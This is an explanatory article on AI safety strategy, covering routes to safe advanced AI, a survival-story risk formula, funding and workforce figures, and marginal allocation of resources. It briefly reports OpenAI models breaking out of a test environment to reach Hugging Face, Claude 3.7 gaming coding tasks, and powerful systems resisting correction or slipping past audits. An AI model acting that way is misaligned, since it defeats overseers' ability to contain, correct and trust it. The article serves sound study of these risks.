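# How AI safety strategies allocate resources across routes to safe advanced AI

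## What are the routes to safe advanced AI, and what does prioritising one mean?

AI safety strategy is the study of how to divide limited resources among different ways of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. The resources are money, skilled people, computing power, calendar time and political influence. Some strategists would use them to ensure that the kind of AI system companies now build behaves as intended. Others would use them to build a different kind of system, enhance human minds first, or slow or stop AI development.

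Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most intellectual work, including AI research. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) plan for AI close to this level, at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They thought it plausible that someone would build such a system by 2030. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. A route is a sequence of developments that would end with advanced AI existing safely, or with people withholding it until it is safe.

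The worry is about AI systems that are both powerful and misaligned. Either property alone is tolerable, because developers can correct or switch off a weak system with the wrong goals, and a powerful system with the right goals is what they are trying to make. People could still misuse such a system, but that is a separate problem. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) reduces the worry to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Much of the support for the second premise comes from an argument by Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power. A system with almost any unintended goal would then have a reason to resist correction, and a capable enough system might succeed.

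In one small case, models have already done harm that nobody asked for. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reports that during testing, OpenAI's models broke out of their confined environment, reached the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. This falls far short of destroying humanity, and many experts think the second premise is wildly overstated.

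How people judge the two premises partly explains which route they favour. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion by what it predicts. In the "dominance" view, the first builder of sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming strategic superiority. In the "extinction" view, humanity will lose control of superintelligent systems. In the "replacement" view, AI will automate a large share of human work without ending or remaking civilisation. Someone who expects dominance has an obvious reason to want a trusted country or company in the lead, while someone who expects extinction would rather nobody led. Someone who expects replacement may see little need for any of the routes below. The three views overlap, and many experts hedge.

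### The main routes

The leading AI companies' safety plans mostly follow one route, which is to align systems like today's and then use them to help align their successors. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, treats the "automated alignment researcher" as a milestone that would make the remaining work easier. For this to work, the early systems must do the research honestly, their results must apply to stronger systems, and developers must not push capabilities past what anyone can make safe in the meantime. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow to do the work alone. But calendar time is probably a tighter constraint than the supply of researchers, since automated researchers need time too.

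The Google DeepMind plan shows the assumptions this route depends on. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would hold AI at human level, and they think automated research could speed up further research in a runaway loop. Because there might be little warning, they want an "anytime" approach, using measures that developers can quickly add to their existing training methods. They grant that other approaches might give stronger theoretical guarantees but doubt that those will be ready. Their most important assumption is continuity, meaning that general capabilities will not jump suddenly while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If so, developers can test each safety measure on one generation of systems and repair it before the next. Progress could still be fast, however. A runaway loop could produce several generations in a few months, and repairs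 would have to keep up, so the plan may have AI take on more of the safety work.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a more openly trial-and-error version, named after the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers fine-tune a model into a helpful and honest agent and audit it along the way by many methods at once, including inspecting its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. When an audit turns up a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. Monitoring after release may catch problems the audits missed. In a modest precedent, tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed the model gaming its coding tasks, and adjustments to the fine-tuning partly fixed this.

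The bumpers work only if the loop ends after a reasonably small number of rounds with a model that shows no warning signs, and if such a model is very probably aligned. A clean result may mislead when training rarely produces aligned models. Suppose, for illustration, that the audits catch 95% of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one. A model that passes is then aligned about 95% of the time if half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, but only about half the time if one attempt in twenty does. The value of the tests therefore depends on how hard alignment was to begin with, which is disputed.

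Each round of retraining in response to the audits also selects slightly for models whose flaws the audits miss. Anthropic considers thousands of rounds plausibly harmless with a full set of excellent audits, but with only two or three audits, a handful of rounds could be enough for the approach to fail. Its plan covers only early systems of roughly human-expert level. The key assumptions become less reliable for more capable systems, but Anthropic hopes that aligned early systems will by then be doing much of the safety research. If alignment proves slow and expensive, the plan works only where competition and regulation leave developers enough time.

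Other researchers would build a different kind of system whose structure removes some of the danger, such as one that explains and predicts but does not act. The new design has to be useful and ready before systems of the present kind become dangerous, and people have to choose it over more capable rivals. It is attractive because it might not fail in the same circumstances as other approaches. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares safety techniques by their failure modes and finds that many techniques plausibly share failure modes, while a few unconventional designs have far fewer of them. Those designs carry a high "safety tax", the cost or lost performance that a developer accepts for safety. Private companies that fear falling behind are unlikely to accept it, though publicly funded projects might. The scarce resources on this route are therefore money and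 computing power held by people who do not need to win a race.

A third proposal is to enhance human minds first. Leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, think that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present cognitive ability. On Carlsmith's account, they would first halt AI development worldwide, then enhance human cognition, either biologically or by emulating brains in software, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. The proposal appeals because enhanced humans inherit human motives by default, whereas developers have to instil an AI system's motives. But the halt must last as long as the enhancement takes, so calendar time is by far the scarcest resource.

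Carlsmith also doubts that human motives are very reassuring. He suggests that people live safely alongside one another largely because nobody is able to take over, and there is no record of humans routinely declining that option when they had it. Humans are also not especially willing to let others modify them or shut them down, though many researchers want that willingness in an AI.

The remaining route is to slow or halt development. For this to work, decision-makers must believe that the danger outweighs the benefits, they must coordinate, and someone must use the extra time well. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) calls widespread political will the first and most central bottleneck. The physical means of restricting development are less of a problem, since frontier AI depends on large quantities of specialised chips from a narrow supply chain,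 where governments can intervene.

Company leaders became more openly supportive of slowing AI development in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Amodei said companies would keep training models but take adequate time to align them, with outside evaluators to confirm this. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment. He is therefore proposing a slowdown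 to support the present-systems route, and is asking for much less than MIRI.

Delay also has a downside, since safe superintelligence might cure diseases and reduce other threats. Carlsmith puts a living person's average chance of dying at about 0.75% a year and the chance of a non-AI existential catastrophe at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed both dangers, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misalignment by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks yearly reductions of that size would be easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades.

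### Reasons for survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's taxonomy, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, suggests that the routes answer different questions, although they can look like competing answers to one. Cappelen and colleagues suppose that humanity is still here in a few thousand years and offer four "survival stories" to explain why. Each story makes one of two premises fail: that AI will become extremely powerful, or that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In alignment, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In oversight, people reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy humanity, which becomes very hard over centuries because small chances of a lapse add up.

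No route aims at a technical plateau, since a plateau would not require anyone to act. Someone who expects one should worry about lesser harms, such as misinformation. The record of progress is evidence against a plateau, and little in 2025 or 2026 has made one seem more likely. Cappelen and colleagues add that disaster may not require superintelligence, because millions of human-level systems running the economy and the weapons could be dangerous enough.

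Slowing or halting AI development aims at a cultural plateau, but most versions aim for less than that story requires. To save humanity by itself, a ban would have to last thousands of years, and no ban on a technology has come close. Decision-makers would first have to agree that the danger exists. As evidence that they did not, Cappelen and colleagues quote Amodei saying in April 2024, "We don't have clear and present danger." His September 2026 essay somewhat weakens that example. The other obstacles are the commercial temptation to continue and the race between developers, in which each reaps the rewards of its own success while everyone shares the risk.

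Competition may be a weaker obstacle to slowing AI development than it looks. In Carlsmith's example of two rival countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have reason to rush if the rival does, but if it holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to your own risk of extinction, and winning may well not be worth that. Restraint can therefore be each side's best response to restraint, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where betrayal pays whatever the other player does. The example breaks down if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because that side will rush regardless, so much of the dispute over slowing down is about whether the danger is real.

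Aligning present systems aims at the alignment story, and building a different kind of system mostly does too. For humanity to survive this way, an AI need not be morally excellent, but it must have no goal, final or instrumental, that destroying humanity would serve. Cappelen and colleagues still think this is hard to achieve. Companies want AI workers that promote one firm's success against another's, which brings those workers into conflict with some humans. AI systems and people will also compete for energy, materials and control. A harmless but useless AI would not be enough, because if it ignored humanity and left for space, developers would keep working until they had one they could exploit. The route through enhanced minds begins with a cultural plateau, and it also has to end in alignment if the enhanced humans eventually build advanced AI.

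The taxonomy also yields a way to estimate the danger. Humanity perishes only if every story fails, so the chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier stories having failed:

P(destruction) = (1 − technical) × (1 − cultural) × (1 − alignment) × (1 − oversight)

Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imaginary people:

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
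|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Multiplication magnifies disagreement. The pessimist's figure is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ on each story only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that a risk below 5% demands real confidence somewhere: a person who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must still give alignment and oversight together at least 75%. (One of their sums looks wrong. For someone who puts every story between 5% and 25%, they give a range of roughly 24% to 81%, but the formula puts the lower end at about 32%.)

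The total depends on how complete the list of stories is. Leonard Dung, a philosopher in Bochum, points to futures in which many superhuman systems, some or all of them misaligned, keep one another in check, and humanity survives even though nobody oversees them in any normal sense. Leaving such futures out inflates the estimate, so he reads the method as giving an upper bound on the risk, while arguments for catastrophe give a lower bound. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a fifth story and concede the point about bounds. But they doubt that the overestimate is large, because a list of the obvious explanations probably includes the right one, as when someone lists reasons why a friend might skip a party. They also describe the four stories as a useful way to divide up the future, but not the only correct one. A missing story may be a small error for a forecaster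 but could be a bigger one for a funder, because it may contain a route that nobody is funding.

An estimate of risk is also not enough to choose a strategy. Cappelen and colleagues say the best strategy depends both on how likely each story is and on how far people can change its likelihood, but the formula covers only the first. For the alignment fan in the table, the formula implies that one extra percentage point on alignment lowers the total risk by 0.43 points, while one extra point on a cultural plateau lowers it by 0.27. Equal improvements therefore reduce risk most on the story one already thinks most likely. But gaining a percentage point on alignment and gaining one on political agreement take different amounts of money and effort, which is easy to miss when people talk about "prioritising" a route.

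### Three senses of "prioritise"

Prioritising a route can mean believing it is the most likely to work, giving it the most resources in total, or giving it the next unit of resources. The same person, with the same beliefs, could prioritise a different route in each sense.

Suppose a foundation has ten grants of $100 million to give, and that success on any one of three routes would avert catastrophe. The routes' chances of success are independent, and all the numbers here are invented. Aligning present systems already has a 40% chance because of what companies spend on it. The foundation's first two grants would each add 5 percentage points, and later ones 1 point each. Building a different kind of system has no chance until it gets six grants, enough for a laboratory and its computing power. Those six raise its chance to 30%, and each further grant adds 1 point. Slowing development starts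 at 10%, and each of the first four grants adds 5 points, after which more money has no effect. The best division is two grants for aligning present systems, six for building a different kind and two for slowing development, which cuts the risk of catastrophe from 54% to 28%.

| Route | Chance before | Grants | Chance after | Total risk if this route got an eleventh grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning present systems | 40% | 2 | 50% | 27.4% |
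| A different kind of system | 0% | 6 | 30% | 27.6% |
| Slowing development | 10% | 2 | 20% | 26.3% |

Aligning present systems is the route most likely to work. Building a different kind of system gets the most money because it is expensive to start. An eleventh grant should go to slowing AI development, where additional money would achieve the most. The foundation therefore prioritises each of the three routes in some sense, and two trustees could disagree about which one it prioritises while agreeing on all the figures.

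Disputes often mix these senses. Carlsmith supports significant effort on restraining AI development but rejects the view that the AI safety community should more or less give up on technical work and pivot to restraint. That dispute is about total shares, so showing that the next dollar should go to restraint would not settle it. "Total" can also mean either one funder's budget or the whole world's spending. A small foundation might sensibly spend its whole budget on a route that should receive a twentieth of the world's spending, if the route currently receives less than that.

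The example's least realistic assumption is that the routes are independent. Slowing development gives alignment researchers more time, so funding a slowdown would improve the first row of the table as well as the third. Failures can also be correlated. If present systems and the new design would fail in the same circumstances, funding both gives less protection than the multiplication suggests. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* concludes more generally that correlated failures make catastrophe much more likely than it may seem.

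### A plan or a playbook

The example also assumed that a route either works or fails. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, distinguishes two ways of thinking about this. One is to make a plan, which suits a situation where failure is the default and several unusual things must all happen. MIRI's proposal is a plan in this sense, because a worldwide halt only postpones the problem unless enhancement follows it. Such plans are fragile. Five necessary steps that each have an 80% chance of success will all succeed only about a third of the time, and completing four of them may achieve nothing.

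Karnofsky prefers a playbook, a set of interventions where a little success with any one helps a little and a lot helps a lot, even if people badly neglect the others. His playbook has four interventions: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. For example, a voluntary safety standard full of loopholes might still make companies somewhat more careful. A more successful one could become the model for regulation that governments enforce, eventually even abroad.

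Which approach is right depends on how likely humanity is to avoid an AI takeover by default. Karnofsky thinks there is a fair chance of avoiding one even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries, and in that case small improvements are worth having. Someone who puts the default chance of survival near zero will see a playbook as a collection of inadequate measures.

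Others would start with the end goal. In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis recommended that people working on AI governance adopt a "theory of victory", which starts by describing an endgame in which existential risk from AI is negligible. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues likewise say in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* that which policies are worth pursuing depends greatly on how one thinks the transition to powerful AI could go well. Carlsmith's waystations fall somewhere between a plan and a playbook. Each is a definite goal, and people can work towards several at once. With a good waystation, it is clear why the path beyond it is easier.

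One argument for keeping an endgame in mind is that plays can work against each other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops a powerful AI system from destroying a small city. The city's destruction might have led to a ban. Because the city survives, nobody restrains development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the old technology and destroys humanity.

They recommend "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn an accident or a near miss into restrictions once it has occurred. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since a given accident may do almost nothing for the chances of a ban, and the harm it causes is certain. The historical evidence that accidents hold back a technology is mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and Three Mile Island badly damaged nuclear power in the United States,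 but cars kill more than a million people a year and keep getting bigger. Nobody knows how far safety work reduces the chance of a ban, but a list of individually helpful interventions would not show that the two can conflict.

### Who allocates what

No one can carry out a strategy for the whole field, because different people control different resources. Funders (foundations, wealthy donors and public research agencies) can pay researchers and advocates and rent computing power, but they do not decide what a company trains or when it releases the result.

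Developers control most of the computing power behind the leading systems, what their own staff work on, and outsiders' access to their models. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. A single developer has much less control over calendar time, because if it slows down alone, it will fall behind once its lead over its rivals runs out.

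Governments control law and public money, can regulate the chip trade, and are the only actors that can make treaties. In the United States, they have used little of this power on frontier AI. A security review of advanced models before release, introduced there in August 2026, is voluntary and its terms are unclear, according to NDTV. Governments can also obstruct a slowdown unintentionally, because antitrust enforcers might not allow companies to coordinate their pace, as The Business Times noted.

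Individual workers control their own labour and, in a small field, can attract a surprising amount of attention. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI development. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused his employers of gambling with people's lives, resigned three days before Amodei's essay appeared. Most workers are simply choosing which of the plays to work on, and Karnofsky regards personal fit as a reasonable way for them to choose. A gifted security engineer probably does more good by protecting an AI company's models from theft than by retraining as a lobbyist, even if the field as a whole needs lobbying most.

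## Where do the money and people go now?

Nobody allocates resources for the whole field or keeps complete accounts of them. The most detailed public record is a July 2026 dataset covering 2005 to mid-2026. Its compiler collected 323 events, such as grants, important papers and the founding of institutes, involving 129 people and organisations. Each entry has a date, a source, a type of work and, where money was involved, an amount. The entries include 79 itemised grants, together worth about $764 million. The compiler also ran keyword searches on a large preprint server to count the research papers that appeared each year on each type of work.

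Field-building received the largest share of the grant money, $326 million (43%). This category includes fellowships, funds that make smaller grants, and large government programmes. Evaluations, meaning tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave, received about $97 million. Interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, received about $1 million. The compiler could not assign another $84 million to any one type of safety work.

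These categories do not match the routes, but they can be roughly mapped onto them. Most of the technical work deals with models of the present kind, so it supports the route of aligning present systems. The clearest funding for a different kind of system is the $74 million, about a tenth of the total, for Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research agency ARIA that seeks mathematical guarantees about how an AI system will behave. Money for slowing development is harder to identify because it falls under governance, which also includes technical standards, summits and company commitments that may not slow development. MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt, has run on about $7.5 million a year. None of the categories covers enhancing human minds.

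### From theory to experiments

Between 2005 and 2013, 67% of the recorded events concerned foundations and strategy, a category that includes philosophical work on large-scale risks, mathematical theories of ideal agents, and forecasting. Between 2024 and mid-2026, that share was 6%, while technical safety research accounted for about 60%. By 2020 it had become clear that advanced AI, if it came, would probably come from large neural networks, which researchers could experiment on.

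The fall in theoretical work's share looks less dramatic in absolute numbers. The dataset has only nine events for 2005 to 2013, and six of them (67%) were theoretical. Of the 82 events in the later period, not counting grants, about five (6%) were. Theoretical work therefore stayed roughly level while everything else grew. Event counts are also a poor measure of activity, because they partly reflect how thoroughly the compiler searched. The compiler searched original announcements and reports in detail for recent years, but had mainly retrospectives to draw on for early years. Still, some of the decline is real. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the oldest institute in the dataset, closed in April 2024, and MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy in the same year.

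Yearly funding for governance also grew, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, which brought it close to the $24.6 million for technical safety. This roughly 46-fold rise may overstate the growth, because in 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found a policy centre at Georgetown University. That grant alone was larger than all the governance funding in the same series for 2020 to 2023.

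### Grants and papers

Research output is often out of proportion to funding. The compiler used the field's average number of papers per grant dollar to predict how many papers each type of work would produce. Interpretability had about 37 times as many as predicted. In a fairly narrow search, the number of papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025.

Much of this gap probably exists because AI companies and investors pay for interpretability research that grant totals don't count. Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish interpretability research by their own employees, whose salaries are not grants. Investors also put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, nearly fifty times the total of all recorded interpretability grants. The dataset lists about $268 million of investment in safety start-ups but leaves it out of the grant total because investors expect a return. So the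 37-fold gap is weak evidence that interpretability is short of money, though it does suggest that independent researchers get little of that money.

Governance, by contrast, gets more grant money than its number of papers would suggest. This is unsurprising, since a policy institute's most useful work may be in unpublished briefings. Theories of ideal agents and "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, also get more grant money than their number of papers would suggest.

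The total for evaluations depends heavily on how the compiler labelled the funding. The dataset has no itemised grants for evaluations before 2024, and then nearly $97 million almost at once. About $66 million of this is the budgets of Canadian, Australian and European Union bodies, which the compiler assigned to evaluations. But some Canadian money pays for alignment research. CIFAR, a Canadian organisation that runs the national AI safety institute's research programme, announced four alignment projects that draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics, each with $165,000 for a year.

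### Governments and philanthropists

Until 2020 almost all the recorded money was philanthropic, and most of it came from Open Philanthropy. (Its total for 2017 was mostly a single $30 million grant to OpenAI.) Governments arrived in force in 2023. Added up by type of funder, the itemised grants look like this:

| Type of funder | Total since 2005 | Largest funders |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $415 million | Open Philanthropy ($177 million), Survival and Flourishing Fund ($144 million) |
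| Government | $339 million | UK AI Security Institute ($159 million), ARIA ($74 million), Canada's institute ($36.5 million) |
| Industry | $9 million | AI Safety Fund ($9 million) |

Industry and philanthropic funding overlap. The AI Safety Fund counts as industry money, but philanthropists such as the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn contributed alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

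Philanthropy has almost certainly provided more money than governments in the years after 2023. The dataset's compiler concluded that governments overtook philanthropy around 2023, because nearly all the government money is recent. That may be true of 2023 itself, when Britain put £100 million into a new AI taskforce. But Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Together, those commitments are about one and a half times what the dataset shows from all governments since 2005. Coefficient Giving committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone, and it expects to pass $1 billion for the year.

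The dataset misses most of this because its $764 million total includes only itemised grants. The compiler kept donors' annual totals separate to avoid counting the same dollars twice. For Open Philanthropy, the annual totals come to about $304 million and the itemised grants to $177 million. The annual totals also depend on definitions. Open Philanthropy's giving for 2024 is about $28 million if one counts the technical safety grants in its public database, about $50 million by its own earlier estimate, and $168 million by its latest. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* also leaves money out because it relies on published grants, and some grants are not public.

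The government entries, by contrast, tend to be too high. Several are budgets that governments announced for four or five years of work, rather than money they have spent. The British figure also seems to include the whole of the Alignment Project, an international research fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), although OpenAI supplied about a fifth of it. Because of government funding, the field no longer depends on a single donor, but philanthropy is still its main source of money.

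### The largest funders in 2026

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| OpenAI Foundation | $7.6 million | About $41 million | $1 billion approved in eight months | All causes, including medicine |
| AISI | Not listed | £66 million | £60 million, before a £120 million increase | The whole institute, by financial year |

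Coefficient Giving has also changed what it funds. Most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI models safely even if they are misaligned, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years. None of these grants is for slowing AI development, although Epoch's data could inform a decision to slow it.

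The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could in principle outspend everyone. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). But until recently it gave away very little, and hardly any of that was for AI safety. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), its 2024 grants included about $2 million for safety research, and in 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 community non-profits, nearly all of its grants that year.

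Giving then increased sharply. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), the foundation committed $1 billion over the eight months to December 2026, of which it had paid out several hundred million. The commitments equal about 0.6% of its holdings. The amount for AI safety is unclear. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's "AI resilience" programme, which was finalising more than $130 million in grants in mid-2026. His *Resilience in the age of AI* lists the programme's four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, young people and the safety of AI models. Only the last is mainly about misalignment, and it covers independent testing, industry standards and foundational research.

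AISI is the largest government funder in the dataset. DSIT, Britain's science and technology ministry, planned to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30, or £240 million over four years. In October 2026 the government added £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), about the same amount as Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, whom AISI has listed as its chief scientist, leads Resolution, so a government institute and a philanthropic funder are drawing on the same small group of senior researchers.

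Most of the security money in that British package is for other dangers. It includes £165 million for defence against biological threats and £130 million for two cybersecurity projects. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also mentions £40 million for a unit that will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, which is closer to misalignment. Adding up everything governments call AI security would therefore greatly overstate what they spend on any of the routes.

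The Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and AISI can add computing power and expert advice. Some of the money goes to work on a different kind of system. One of the projects is "Scientist AI" at LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build an AI system that does not act as an agent.

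However, funders may not pay out all the money they announce. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund attached to a cryptocurrency exchange, planned at its launch in 2022 to give away about $160 million. The dataset records only $18.7 million in named AI safety grants before the exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients had to give money back. Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is likewise a stake in one company, and its promise of $25 billion for AI resilience and medicine has no fixed schedule.

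### People

The most recent estimate of the workforce is from 2025. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts full-time equivalents, so that two people working half-time make one worker:

| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 |
| Non-technical, such as governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

The number of technical workers doubled while the number of non-technical workers grew fivefold, raising the non-technical share from a quarter to nearly half. By headcount, the field is less dominated by technical research than grants and events may suggest. Policy work needs little computing power, so many people can do it on a modest budget.

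The total is probably too low. One reader objected that it omitted dozens of organisations doing at least some AI safety work. The author replied that the count included every organisation found in the search that focused on advanced AI safety or contributed significantly to it, and agreed to look at the missing ones. The total is also out of date. The July 2026 dataset lists 24 new organisations for 2024 alone, many with one to five staff, and funding has grown very quickly since the 2025 count.

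Money now seems to be growing faster than the workforce. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2025 come to about $320,000 for each of the 1,100 workers, and its expected commitments for 2026 to more than $900,000. This money is not all for one year's salaries, since many grants last several years and the organisation encourages grantees to spend more on computing power as well as on pay. Unless the workforce has roughly tripled since the count, there is more money per worker than a year ago. Coefficient Giving says that promising projects outnumber the people available to work on them, and that its own growth depends mainly on staff time.

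It hopes to recruit some founders from the leading AI companies. That would increase the number of independent organisations, but it would add to the safety workforce only if those people weren't already working on safety, for example if they had been building more capable systems.

### Neglect and excess

These figures do not show which types of work need more money, because a type with 1% of the grants may already have enough and one with 43% may still need more.

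Grants may be a small part of what supports an area of research, as with interpretability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements, has no itemised grants in the dataset, but AI companies use it routinely and pay for it themselves.

Types of work also differ in what they cost. Suppose a mathematical research programme needs 20 people at $250,000 a year each, and only 20 suitable people exist. It would be fully funded at $5 million, or 0.5% of a $1 billion budget. A laboratory that trains its own large models might need $500 million to be useful at all. If it received $200 million it would have 20% of the same budget and still achieve very little. (These numbers are invented.)

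Field-building, which has the largest share in the table, pays to train people who may later work on alignment, government policy or new designs. All the routes need such people, so cutting field-building because its share is large could harm every route.

Unfunded proposals are better evidence of a shortage than shares are, but still ambiguous. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports more than 800 applications for the Alignment Project's first 60 grants, so at least nine in ten failed. Many were presumably weak. But OpenAI said it contributed partly because there was a large pool of proposals that experts had already reviewed, which suggests that the fund could have used more money. This is compatible with Coefficient Giving's complaint about a shortage of people, because academics with a modest project may lack money while a funder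 with $100 million cannot find anyone to run a new institute.

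## Where should the next unit of resources go?

A funder deciding where to put more money, labour or computing power has to compare marginal returns, meaning how much one more unit would reduce the risk on each route. The basic rule is to move resources to routes with higher marginal returns until the returns are equal. For example, if another $1 million would do more good in alignment research than in lobbying, shifting $1 million from lobbying to alignment research is an improvement. Returns usually converge as money moves because funders take the best opportunities first, so each further million reduces risk by less. A route should get nothing if even its first unit would do less good than another unit elsewhere.

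### Ten units and two routes

Suppose a funder has ten units of resources to divide between two routes, A and B (all the numbers are invented). With x units, A succeeds with probability 0.4(1 − e^(−x/5)). With y units, B succeeds with probability 0.2(1 − e^(−y/2)). A is more promising because its probability of success has a ceiling of 0.4, compared with 0.2 for B. But B responds faster to resources, since it needs only two units to get 63% of the way to its ceiling, while A needs five.

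Assume that success on either route is enough to avert catastrophe and that the two succeed or fail independently. If p is A's chance and q is B's, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Improving A matters only in the cases where B fails, and vice versa, so the marginal returns are:

A: 0.08e^(−x/5) × (1 − q)

B: 0.1e^(−y/2) × (1 − p)

These are equal when A has about 7.1 units and B about 2.9.

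| Units for A | Units for B | A's chance | B's chance | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 34.6% | 0% | 34.6% |
| 8 | 2 | 31.9% | 12.6% | 40.5% |
| 7 | 3 | 30.1% | 15.5% | 41.0% |
| 6 | 4 | 28.0% | 17.3% | 40.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 25.3% | 18.4% | 39.0% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 19.9% | 19.9% |

A funder who allocates the units one at a time, always where the next one does the most good, also ends at seven and three. The first unit goes to B, the less promising route, because it adds 7.9 percentage points there and 7.3 in A. The next three go to A. Being one unit off the best split in either direction lowers the total by about half a point, while putting everything into A lowers it by more than six.

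Some plans succeed only if both routes do, such as MIRI's plan for a halt followed by cognitive enhancement. The chance of success is then p × q, and the best division is about six units for A and four for B. B gets one more unit than before because each point added to its chance is now multiplied by A's chance, which is larger. Even with this division, the plan has less than a 5% chance of success.

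### When the rule fails

The rule relies on diminishing returns. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists with two ways of working out a molecule's structure, X-ray images and guesswork with toy models. One of his return curves has the same form as those above. If the two methods can't both succeed, he showed, dividing the chemists is best whenever

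ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN

where p₁ and p₂ are the two ceilings, N is the number of chemists and k is how fast both methods respond to effort. A community should therefore divide if it is large, if its methods respond quickly, or if their prospects are close.

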